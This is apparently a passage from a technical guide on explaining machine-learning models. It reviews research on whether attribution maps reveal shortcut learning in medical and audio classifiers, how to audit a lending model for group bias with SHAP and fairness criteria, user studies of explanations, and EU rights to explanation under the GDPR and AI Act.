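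Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the maps would not alert anyone to an unknown tag. The figures for guided backpropagation support this, since the two models' maps were very similar. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which means that their maps differed considerably. Maps from two normal models trained separately might differ just as much, so it's impossible to tell from these scores whether the tag caused the difference. An analyst also usually has no normal version of the model to compare it with.

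The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. When the user tested for the shortcuts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. If the user tested only medical concepts such as the wrist, the results for shortcut and normal models looked alike. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They could expose a known mark if the user started from an image that contained it.

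### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that recognised dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

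| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No kind of explanation led participants to reject the shortcut model unless they had been warned, and even then only those who used TCAV rejected it. The researchers conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible mark if the user already suspects it, but are unreliable for finding an unknown one.

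The ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations than this suggests. Among people who received no warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating for the shortcut model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. The explanations apparently raised some doubt, but a neutral rating would not stop a hospital from using a faulty model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had earlier found a similar gap between what the maps showed and how people used them. The maps closely matched a planted background, but the researchers warned that this might not lead to reliable decisions.

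The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues in "Questions that an attribution cannot answer" is a further reason for caution.

### A reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain information about unknown shortcuts, even if people can't see it. For each kind of mark, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 0.5.

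| Dataset and mark | Integrated Gradients | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Most surprisingly, with Integrated Gradients on 3dshapes, the classifier was still right at least 98% of the time on images that neither contained the mark nor belonged to the class associated with it. Yet the researchers found nothing in the maps that a person could use.

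Cardozo and colleagues also show that SSIM can be hard to interpret. In one test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, while perfect maps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images in their own setting, so the usual thresholds may not carry over from one dataset to another.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues studied what a person can notice when examining one model, while Cardozo and colleagues studied whether a trained program can separate two known populations of models. Cardozo and colleagues never gave their classifier a description of the mark, but they trained it on 70 models with the same kind of mark. A hospital that could train such models would already know what to look for, and could paste the mark onto some images and measure the effect. A stronger reply to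 Adebayo and colleagues would be to test the classifier on a kind of mark absent from its training. Until someone shows that this works on realistic images, their practical advice stands.

### Recent cases and methods

Two scanners of the same model can differ enough to create a shortcut. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. They used calf images from two scanners, covering 295 people, some healthy and some with narrowed leg arteries. Even after the researchers corrected the visible differences between the scanners' images, a network identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

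They then varied the correlation between scanner and disease in the training data. With equal numbers of people in every category, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that 75% of the people on one scanner were ill and 25% on the other. A model trained at that level did well only on test data with a similar or stronger skew. It tended to classify people from one scanner as ill and people from the other as healthy. Models showed some bias even at a correlation of 0.25, a split of 62.5% and 37.5%. Models trained on balanced data treated the scanners about equally.

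As the correlation grew, average Grad-CAM maps shifted from the middle of the tissue to noisy areas, including the space above the skin. The researchers could interpret this shift because they had a model without the shortcut for comparison and knew where each scanner produced noise. The two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so scanners of the same version might be harder to tell apart. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found that a patient's sex can serve as a shortcut in the same way. A model trained on data in which every ill person was male lost 0.21 in AUC on balanced test data.

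Nobody can point to a patient's sex in such an image as they can to a tag. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a method called OSCAR for shortcuts of this kind. It compares the audited model with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. For each model, it ranks the regions of the image by attribution. It then calculates how well the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, after removing what the balanced model explains:

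partial correlation = ( *r*ₜₐ − *r*ₜᵦ *r*ₐᵦ ) / √( (1 − *r*ₜᵦ²)(1 − *r*ₐᵦ²) )

Here t is the audited model, a the attribute model and β the balanced one. If *r*ₜₐ = 0.7, *r*ₜᵦ = 0.5 and *r*ₐᵦ = 0.4, the result is 0.63, which would suggest a shortcut but not prove one, because two models can use the same region for different reasons. The auditor has to name the attribute in advance but doesn't need to know where it appears.

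OSCAR averages over the whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. To find such shortcuts, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) calculates a map for each image and groups similar maps. Across five datasets, some groups had much higher error rates than others, so an auditor could inspect the images in those groups first.

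A method for audio comes closer to finding shortcuts that nobody suspected. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extracts the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models describe each part in words, and a language model lists the concepts that recur. A person reading the list might notice, for example, that the classifier uses laughter to predict applause. The researchers tested the method on datasets in which they controlled the shortcuts. It probably works best for sounds that are easy to name.

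### Attribution, clustering and new sites

Attribution is only one way to look for shortcuts, and the alternatives fail in different circumstances.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, then altering the input | Whether the model relies on a particular mark | Someone has to suspect the mark |
| Clustering attribution maps | Recurring patterns across many images | A person has to recognise the shortcut in each cluster |
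| Clustering errors | Groups of cases that the model gets wrong | Doesn't identify the cue behind the errors |
| Testing at a new site | A loss of performance, whatever its cause | Misses shortcuts that also work at the new site |

Clustering errors can reveal a shortcut only if the data contains enough cases that contradict it. In the invented X-ray data, the program that reads only the tag makes 250 mistakes, on 200 healthy hospital patients and 50 clinic patients with pneumonia. Grouping these mistakes by source would quickly show that the program relies on the tag. If every hospital patient had pneumonia and no clinic patient did, the program would make no mistakes to cluster.

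Testing at a new site is the best place to start when suitable data exist, because nobody has to guess the mark first. The lender could test on data from another branch or a later year. Performance may also fall because the new site has different patients or defines the disease differently, so a fall doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether the definition of the disease explained their gap in performance by relabelling their external images to count only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

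A good result at a new site can also be misleading. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube used to treat them. A model that detects tubes could do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but miss emergency department patients who don't have a tube yet. To find this shortcut, an auditor could test the model separately on untreated patients.

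## Auditing a model for group bias

When a shortcut is a proxy for a person's sex or ethnicity, the errors it causes can mainly affect one group. An audit for this bias first measures how often the lender approves applicants from each group, how often the model is wrong about them, and whether its predicted risks match their actual default rates. These measurements establish whether there is a disparity, and attribution can then help find where in the model it arises.

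### Approval, error and calibration rates

Suppose the lender tests its model on the 10,000 past applicants, using cross-validation so that nobody's prediction comes from a model trained on their own record. It knows who defaulted because all of them received loans. With the lender's limit on predicted risk, the model would have produced these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 6,960 of 8,000 (87%) | 1,680 of 2,000 (84%) |
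| Defaulters refused | 280 of 400 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Repayers refused | 760 of 7,600 (10%) | 180 of 1,800 (10%) |
| Defaulters among those refused | 280 of 1,040 (27%) | 140 of 320 (44%) |
| Defaulters among those approved | 120 of 6,960 (1.7%) | 60 of 1,680 (3.6%) |

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, define the three main criteria for judging such figures:

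- Independence, or demographic parity: the groups have equal approval rates.
- Separation, or equalised odds: the model refuses the same share of defaulters in each group, and the same share of repayers.
- Sufficiency: a decision means the same in each group, so refused applicants have equal default rates, and so do approved ones. For predicted probabilities, the counterpart is calibration within each group.

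The lender's model meets only the second criterion. A refusal multiplies the odds of default by 0.70/0.10 = 7 in both groups, but group B starts with higher odds, so a larger share of its refused applicants are defaulters. When default rates differ, no realistic model can meet all three criteria. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues regard the choice between the criteria as a matter of ethical values.

The law also affects the choice. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes two theories of harm in American law. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking process produces unequal outcomes, while disparate treatment means the lender uses a protected attribute, or a proxy for one, to make decisions. To measure disparate impact, lenders often divide one group's approval rate by the other's. Here the ratio is 84/87, or 0.97, but group B's refusal rate is 23% higher than group A's, so an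 auditor should ask for both rates. The rates also need confidence intervals, since group B has only 200 defaulters.

### Splitting the gap between features

Suppose a model's average predicted risk of default is 5% for group A and 10% for group B, and these averages match the actual default rates. The model is calibrated on average in each group, but its average predictions still differ by 5 percentage points. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a page in SHAP's documentation, shows how to divide such a gap among features.

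By completeness, each applicant's prediction is the base value plus the SHAP values φⱼ:

*f*(*x*) = base value + Σⱼ φⱼ(*x*)

The analyst averages this equation over each group and subtracts one average from the other. If both groups have the same background data, the base value cancels:

mean *f* in B − mean *f* in A = Σⱼ ( mean φⱼ in B − mean φⱼ in A )

For the lender, with all applicants as background and a base value of 6%, the result might be:

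| Feature | Mean SHAP value, group A | Mean SHAP value, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.4 | +1.6 | 2.0 |
| Postcode | −0.5 | +2.0 | 2.5 |
| Everything else | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total, in percentage points | −1.0 | +4.0 | 5.0 |

The shared background is essential. If the analyst explained each group against its own members, the mean SHAP values would sum to zero within each group, and the whole gap between the groups would appear as a difference between their base values.

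The same algebra works on any subset of the data. An analyst interested in separation could compare the groups among defaulters only. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) derives a version for people who share a characteristic that the auditor accepts as a reason for different treatment. If the lender's auditor accepts loan length as a reason, the analyst could divide the gap within short loans and within long loans separately.

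Splitting the gap between groups by feature can also reveal effects that cancel out. The SHAP documentation simulates 10,000 borrowers with two errors in the women's records. The records understate their job histories, which raises their predicted risk, and miss some of their defaults, which lowers it. The average gap between women and men is too small to measure, but the split shows both effects. The model picks up the effect of the missing defaults through a "brand X purchase score" correlated with sex, so women who don't shop at brand X still get worse scores than they should.

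The split explains average predictions, so it can miss differences in decisions. Two groups could have the same average predicted risk, but more members of one group could exceed the lender's limit if that group's predictions were more spread out. To explain the gap in refusals directly, the analyst can calculate SHAP values for the decision, coded as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

### Why the postcode result is not proof of an unfair proxy

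Postcode accounts for half of the lender's gap, but those 2.5 points could have several causes. People in some districts may default more often because their jobs are less secure. The lender may have recorded addresses less accurately for one group. Its staff may have wrongly marked late payers from group B as defaulters, and postcode may help the model reproduce that mistake.

The SHAP documentation illustrates this ambiguity with simulated records that understate women's incomes. The split assigns the gap to reported income, as it would if women really earned less. The remedies differ because a lender can correct a recording error but has to decide what to do about a real difference in risk.

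One useful check is whether postcode predicts default within each group. Take the district from the section on counting imbalance, where 70% of applicants belong to group B, and suppose that group A's default rate is 5% and group B's is 10% both there and everywhere else. The district's overall default rate is then:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%

A model without a group column could learn that the district is riskier than average, although living there makes no difference to risk within either group. Postcode would then improve predictions only because it indicates group membership, and the model would overestimate the risk of group A applicants who live there. But if both groups defaulted more often in the district than elsewhere, postcode would help predict default even after accounting for group membership, though using it might still be unfair or unlawful.

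This check follows a US Federal Reserve definition, cited by Sharma, of a proxy as a feature that predicts the outcome only through its association with the group. Sharma objects that under this definition, whether a feature is a proxy depends on what the model predicts. That is inconvenient for a company screening features for many models, but reasonable for an auditor examining one model.

The SHAP documentation also suggests training a diagnostic model with the protected attribute included. In the simulation, the part of the gap that had been assigned to the purchase score moved entirely to sex, while the part assigned to job history did not change. The documentation concludes that the first part came from biased labels and the second from a biased feature. This works because the simulated women and men have the same true default rate. In the lender's data, any effect of the group column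 would combine biased labels with real differences in default, which the diagnostic model couldn't separate.

### Why a zero attribution does not clear a model

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposed using a protected attribute's SHAP values to test for demographic parity. A model passes if the values are close to zero. The lender's model would pass automatically because it has no group column, even though its average predictions differ by 5 points between groups.

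Proxies can provide the missing information. Examples in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) include names on a CV and a person's browsing history.

A zero can mislead even if the attribute is available to the explainer. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, includes a proof that the zero test works for linear models with independent features, and an example of how it fails otherwise. In the example, *x* is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the protected attribute is *x*², and the model's output is *x*. The attribute's marginal SHAP value is zero because the model doesn't use it. Its conditional value is also zero, because the average of *x* is 0 whether *x*² is 1 or 4. But a lender that refused everyone with an output above 1.5 would refuse half of the people with *x*² =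 4 and nobody with *x*² = 1.

In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, with race among its inputs. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education, but the network predicted high income for one racial grouping at 56% of the rate for the other. They suggest that the network used race indirectly, through correlated features.

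The result shows that a feature can have a low SHAP value even when there is a large disparity between groups. It is weaker evidence of proxy use, since differences in recorded income could also explain the differences in predictions. The comparison covers 500 people, and the tool forces the five race categories into two groups, which the researchers acknowledge is unsuitable for attributes with more than two values.

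Searching for proxies by correlation can miss those that identify only some members of a group. In one of Sharma's simulations, 20% of people belonged to the protected group. In one tenth of the feature's range the share was 91%, yet the feature's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, therefore proposes finding the range or category with the highest share of group members and comparing its odds of membership with the overall odds. For the district where 70% of applicants belong to group B, compared with 20% overall, the ratio is:

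(0.7/0.3) / (0.2/0.8) ≈ 9.3

Sharma uses illustrative limits of 19 in one experiment and 3 in another, so the district would pass at one limit and fail at the other. The ratio makes rare and common groups comparable, but the company still has to choose the limit. The test also covers only one feature at a time and doesn't involve the model, so it can't detect combinations of features or show whether the model uses a proxy.

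### Predicting the group from the attributions

If a classifier can predict group membership from the features, the data contain information about the group. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing whether a model uses that information by training the classifier on the model's SHAP values instead. The method trains the model on one part of the data, trains the classifier on a second, and measures the classifier's AUC on a third. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

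In simulated data where one feature was correlated with the group but irrelevant to the outcome, the AUC stayed close to 0.5, while a classifier trained on the features themselves gave a false alarm.

Ferrara, a co-author, includes the work in the 2026 thesis, with results for American census data. For models that predict income, the AUC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.80 depending on which two racial groups the researchers compared, and was 0.50 for randomly assigned groups. The table compares this test with one that uses only the model's predictions.

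| Prediction task and groups | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Income: Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Income: Black and Mixed | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Commuting time: Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same address as last year: Asian and Mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |

In the last two rows, the predictions contain almost no information about the group, but the SHAP values contain a good deal. This can happen when different features push the groups' predictions in opposite directions and the effects cancel.

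An AUC above chance shows that the model uses information that differs between the groups. Ferrara interprets it as proof that the model treats the groups differently, which goes too far if "treatment" has its everyday meaning. Suppose the lender applied one formula, based only on debt ratio, to everyone. If group B had higher debt ratios on average, its SHAP values would differ from group A's and the model would fail the test, although two applicants with the same debt ratio would always get the same prediction. After a failed test, the auditor still has to decide whether the model's use of that information is justified.

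An AUC near 0.5 doesn't rule out bias either, because the second classifier may be too weak to detect it. For one XGBoost model of income, the AUC was 0.63 with a single decision tree as the second classifier and 0.82 with logistic regression. Logistic regression can also miss differences between groups. Suppose a model's output is *x*₁ − *x*₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 at random, and one group consists of everyone whose two values match. The output is always 0 in that group and always 1 or −1 in the other. But each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, and no weighted sum of them separates the groups better than chance. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of classifier, including some that can learn interactions.

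### Explaining the gap with subgroups

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a difference in average predictions between two populations to subgroups of people rather than to features. At each split of a decision tree, the method compares the share of each population that takes each branch. It then uses the Shapley formula to calculate how much each change in these shares contributes to the gap.

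Suppose the lender used a small decision tree that predicts a risk of 17% for self-employed applicants, 5% for salaried applicants with high debt and 1% for other salaried applicants. In group A, 20% of applicants are self-employed and 25% of salaried applicants have high debt. In group B, both shares are 50%.

| Share of self-employed from | Share with high debt from | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
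| Group A | Group A | 5.0% |
| Group B | Group A | 9.5% |
| Group A | Group B | 5.8% |
| Group B | Group B | 10.0% |

Switching the share of self-employed adds 4.5 points if it happens first and 4.2 if it happens second, an average of 4.35. The other change adds 0.65 on average, for a total of 5. An auditor may find this breakdown easier to investigate than a score for "employment type", because it identifies a specific difference between the groups and anyone can check the shares by counting.

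For a tree ensemble, ShapShift analyses each tree separately and selects the one that leaves the smallest part of the gap unexplained. For other models, it trains a decision tree to analyse. Bewley and colleagues tested it on 250 differences between American states and years, and the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model.

They didn't test the method on protected groups, though the calculation would be the same. Even when the unexplained part is small, other explanations may fit. Another tree might divide people by postcode and account for the gap just as well. When the method trains its own tree, it may attribute some of the gap to a feature the audited model doesn't use. The results also can't show why more people in group B are self-employed, or whether the model's 17% for them is accurate.

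### When retraining changes the culprit

If postcode and debt ratio are strongly correlated, retraining can change how much of the gap is attributed to each. In the lender's first model, debt ratio accounts for 2 points of the gap and postcode for 2.5. In a second model, trained with another random seed, debt ratio might account for 3.5 points and postcode for 1. The total gap is still 5 points, but an auditor would name postcode as the main source in the first model and debt ratio in the second.

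*The Attribution Impossibility* applies its theorem on collinear features to bias audits. If a proxy and an ordinary feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, audits of two separately trained models rank them in opposite orders about half the time. In the paper's example, a ZIP code ranks third in one model and eighth in the next.

The paper adds that such a result depends on the random seed and not on how much the model relies on the protected attribute. This is misleading, because the two models may really differ in how much they use postcode. The auditor therefore needs the deployed model's own scores as well as any average over retrained models. With either, it is safer to report correlated features together. Here, debt ratio and postcode together account for 4.5 points in each model.

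### What an auditor should ask for

An audited company can make the explanations it supplies look harmless, a risk that the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also recognises, so they are not independent evidence. The auditor should ask for the means to calculate the results independently:

- **Individual records.** These should include each applicant's features, prediction, decision, group and eventual outcome, so that the auditor can recalculate every rate. Refused applicants should be included even though their outcomes are unknown.
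- **The source of the group labels.** American lenders often estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. If the auditor uses such labels to test postcode, part of any association comes from the way the lender made the labels.
- **Access to the deployed model.** The auditor can then choose the background data, calculate the attributions and change inputs directly. For example, the auditor could replace the postcodes of 500 applicants from each group with other realistic ones and count how many decisions change.
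- **Models retrained without the suspected features.** *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) recommends removing one feature at a time and checking whether the disparity remains. If the lender's gap fell only from 5 points to 4.5 without postcode, other columns would probably be supplying much of the same information. Removing correlated features together would test this.
- **Alternatives that the lender considered.** Removing a feature is not the only option. Sharma suggests that a lender could cap the length of credit history so that it no longer identifies older applicants but still helps to predict default. The auditor should see how each alternative affects accuracy and the approval rates of both groups, since a change can narrow the gap simply by refusing more people from group A.
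- **Evidence about the labels.** The auditor needs to know who decided that a borrower had defaulted, and whether staff gave both groups the same time to pay. A sample of original case files can reveal errors that the model has learned as if they were facts.

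## Reading and reporting explanations

People can misread an attribution even when it is correct. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with SHAP charts and plots of InterpretML's additive models, and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A bank's customers and case reviewers usually know less about the methods than these participants did.

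### An audit with fraud analysts

In 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether SHAP-style explanations help people who review risky cases, and whether the version matters. Their 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. Together they completed 3,735 case reviews, using data on card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and maternal health.

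For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short automatically generated statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied the version of Shapley value and did not tell participants which one they saw. They also included some cases without an explanation for comparison.

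The versions differ in how they fill in absent features. In the table, accuracy and confidence are odds ratios relative to no explanation, so 1 means no effect. Clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| Absent features filled in with | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Correct top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
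| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Values from real cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Real values, each drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Real cases with selected predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

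No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the version with the highest estimate, 1.19, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If participants were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be between 77% and 87%, so a useful improvement remains possible.

Three versions clearly raised confidence. If 40% of decisions without an explanation were made with strong confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine. More confidence without more accuracy is a reason to worry, but to show over-reliance, researchers would have to compare how often people accept the model's mistakes with and without an explanation.

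To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values, then compared the results with a slower, more precise calculation. The networks were least accurate for the two versions that raised participants' confidence most, agreeing with the slower calculation about the top feature only 63% and 53% of the time (last column of the table). The results for these two versions may therefore partly reflect approximation errors.

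Benchmark scores did not predict what people found helpful. Filling in zeros scored best on a deletion test but was rated lowest for clarity. Using real cases with selected predictions scored best on the insertion test and concentrated the attributions on the fewest features, but participants often found it confusing. When the researchers compared individual cases, adjusting for difficulty and experience, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

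Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are useful for debugging but can't replace tests with users. User tests can't replace benchmarks either, because an explanation that users find clear may describe the model badly. The version that participants found clearest draws every absent feature separately, so it creates more impossible people than the ordinary marginal version. Marginal values remain a reasonable choice for the lender. They had little effect on confidence and were slightly clearer than average, but the study gives no evidence that they would help the lender's staff make better decisions.

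### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card stating which conclusions the explanation supports. They developed the idea from model cards, short standard descriptions of a model's purpose and limits. An explanation card covers a single explanation, and the provider has to run extra tests on the model to fill it in.

One of these tests is whether similar people get similar SHAP values. Suppose that, among applicants similar to the one being explained, each score φⱼ differs from that applicant's by at most εⱼ. By completeness, their predictions *f*(*x*) can then differ from the applicant's, *f*(*x*₀), by at most the sum of these limits:

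| *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀) | ≤ Σⱼ εⱼ

SHAP values can be stable only where the model's predictions are, because they add up to the difference between the prediction and a fixed baseline. If the lender's model has ten features and gives two similar applicants risks of 0.08 and 0.20, the applicants' SHAP values must differ by at least 0.012 for at least one feature. Better software can't remove that difference. Stable predictions don't guarantee stable SHAP values, however, because a rise in the SHAP value for debt can cancel a fall in the one for income.

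Günther and colleagues also test whether SHAP values can be read as separate effects. Within a group of similar people, they measure how much each feature's SHAP value varies among those with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε for all *d* features, an additive model can reproduce the original model's predictions for the group with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε. With ten features and a standard deviation of 0.001 for each SHAP value, the root-mean-square error is at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, or one percentage point. An analyst could then read the chart for debt as showing roughly how changing debt affects the model's prediction.

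Their example card for doctors uses a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. It plots the SHAP values for age, with dotted lines marking the largest and smallest changes in prediction when the researchers vary each neighbour's age. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the chart to judge what a different age would do. The lines come from the patients tested, so they aren't guaranteed to hold for anyone else.

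A second card advises a refused loan applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this advice holds only if she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job might. The model is a single decision tree, so these limits are fairly easy to find. For a large ensemble, they could be harder to calculate and too complicated to explain in a letter.

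The lender's card for the applicant with a predicted risk of 0.20 might look like this, with invented test results:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Why is this applicant's predicted risk 0.20, when the average is 0.06? |
| Method and version | Interventional TreeSHAP from shap 0.54.1, applied to the deployed XGBoost model |
| Background data and class mix | 1,000 past applicants, of whom 60 defaulted (6%, as in the full records) |
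| Output scale | Probability of default |
| Result | Missed payments +0.10, debt +0.06, income −0.02 |
| Stability: new background samples | No score changed by more than 0.01 |
| Stability: 25 retrained models | Missed payments ranked first in 24; debt's score ranged from +0.02 to +0.09 |
| Stability: 50 similar applicants | Debt's score ranged from −0.01 to +0.08 |
| Direct query | With £7,000 of debt instead of £8,000, the risk is 0.22; with £5,000, it is 0.14 |
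| Conclusions not supported | That any repayment lowers the predicted risk; that repaying debt makes default less likely; that similar applicants have similar scores for debt; that the model treats groups A and B fairly |

The entry for retrained models describes the lender's training procedure, while the others describe the model that made the decision. "Checking an explanation for stability and faithfulness" explains how to produce these figures.

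Günther and colleagues leave user testing to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the cards prevent misreading. A reader who is confused by a chart with four bars may not read a card with ten rows. Günther and colleagues accept that their SHAP card is more technical than the one for loan applicants, and expect different audiences to need different cards. The lender could keep the full card for auditors and send the applicant only the question, the result, the direct query and the warnings. Filling in the card would be worthwhile even if no customer saw it, because the lender would have to run the checks.

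### The right to an explanation under EU data protection law

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet told the customer it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal.

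An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which that value stays the same. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the same rule produced over the surrounding year, so she could check the firm's answer.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated.

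The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far changes to the personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

A list of top attributions probably doesn't meet this standard by itself. It may omit some of the data used, and it doesn't explain the comparison behind the scores. The applicant also can't learn from "+0.06 for debt" what would have changed the result. The direct query on the lender's card shows this, and it closely fits the Court's suggestion. The lender could add a plain description of the data it used and of its limit of 0.15. It would also have to check whether the attributions are faithful, because the right concerns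 the procedure "actually applied".

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to explanation that also covers decisions in which people take part. *Article 86*, whose current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

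Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The page *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, written before the Act was amended, gives that date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable then. The amending regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, but didn't change Article 86.

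The AI Act's right to an explanation may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. The amended Act covers systems already in service at that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have separate rules. Read literally, this would exempt a lender that started using its model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design. A court might read the provisions differently. The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions in any case.

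Attributions cover only part of what Article 86 requires. They may identify some main elements of the decision, but they don't show whether the decision was fully automated, where the lender set its limit or whether an employee could overrule the result. Günther and colleagues suggest that a lender could use explanation cards as a starting point for its answer to the applicant.

In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, calls for explanations detailed enough for people to recognise discrimination, poor data or a lack of human oversight, and then complain. It also wants companies to provide them without waiting for a request. BEUC argues that a right to complain is of little use to people who can't tell that anything went wrong.

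That is a strong argument for disclosing how the lender tests and supervises its model. But an explanation of one decision can't achieve everything BEUC expects of it. If staff wrongly recorded late payers from group B as defaulters, no refused applicant could discover this from their own scores. Finding the error requires records of many people, which regulators and auditors can more easily obtain. Companies can object that detailed disclosure reveals trade secrets or helps applicants manipulate their data. The Court's procedure addresses the concern about secrets by letting a regulator or judge see information that may be withheld from the applicant.

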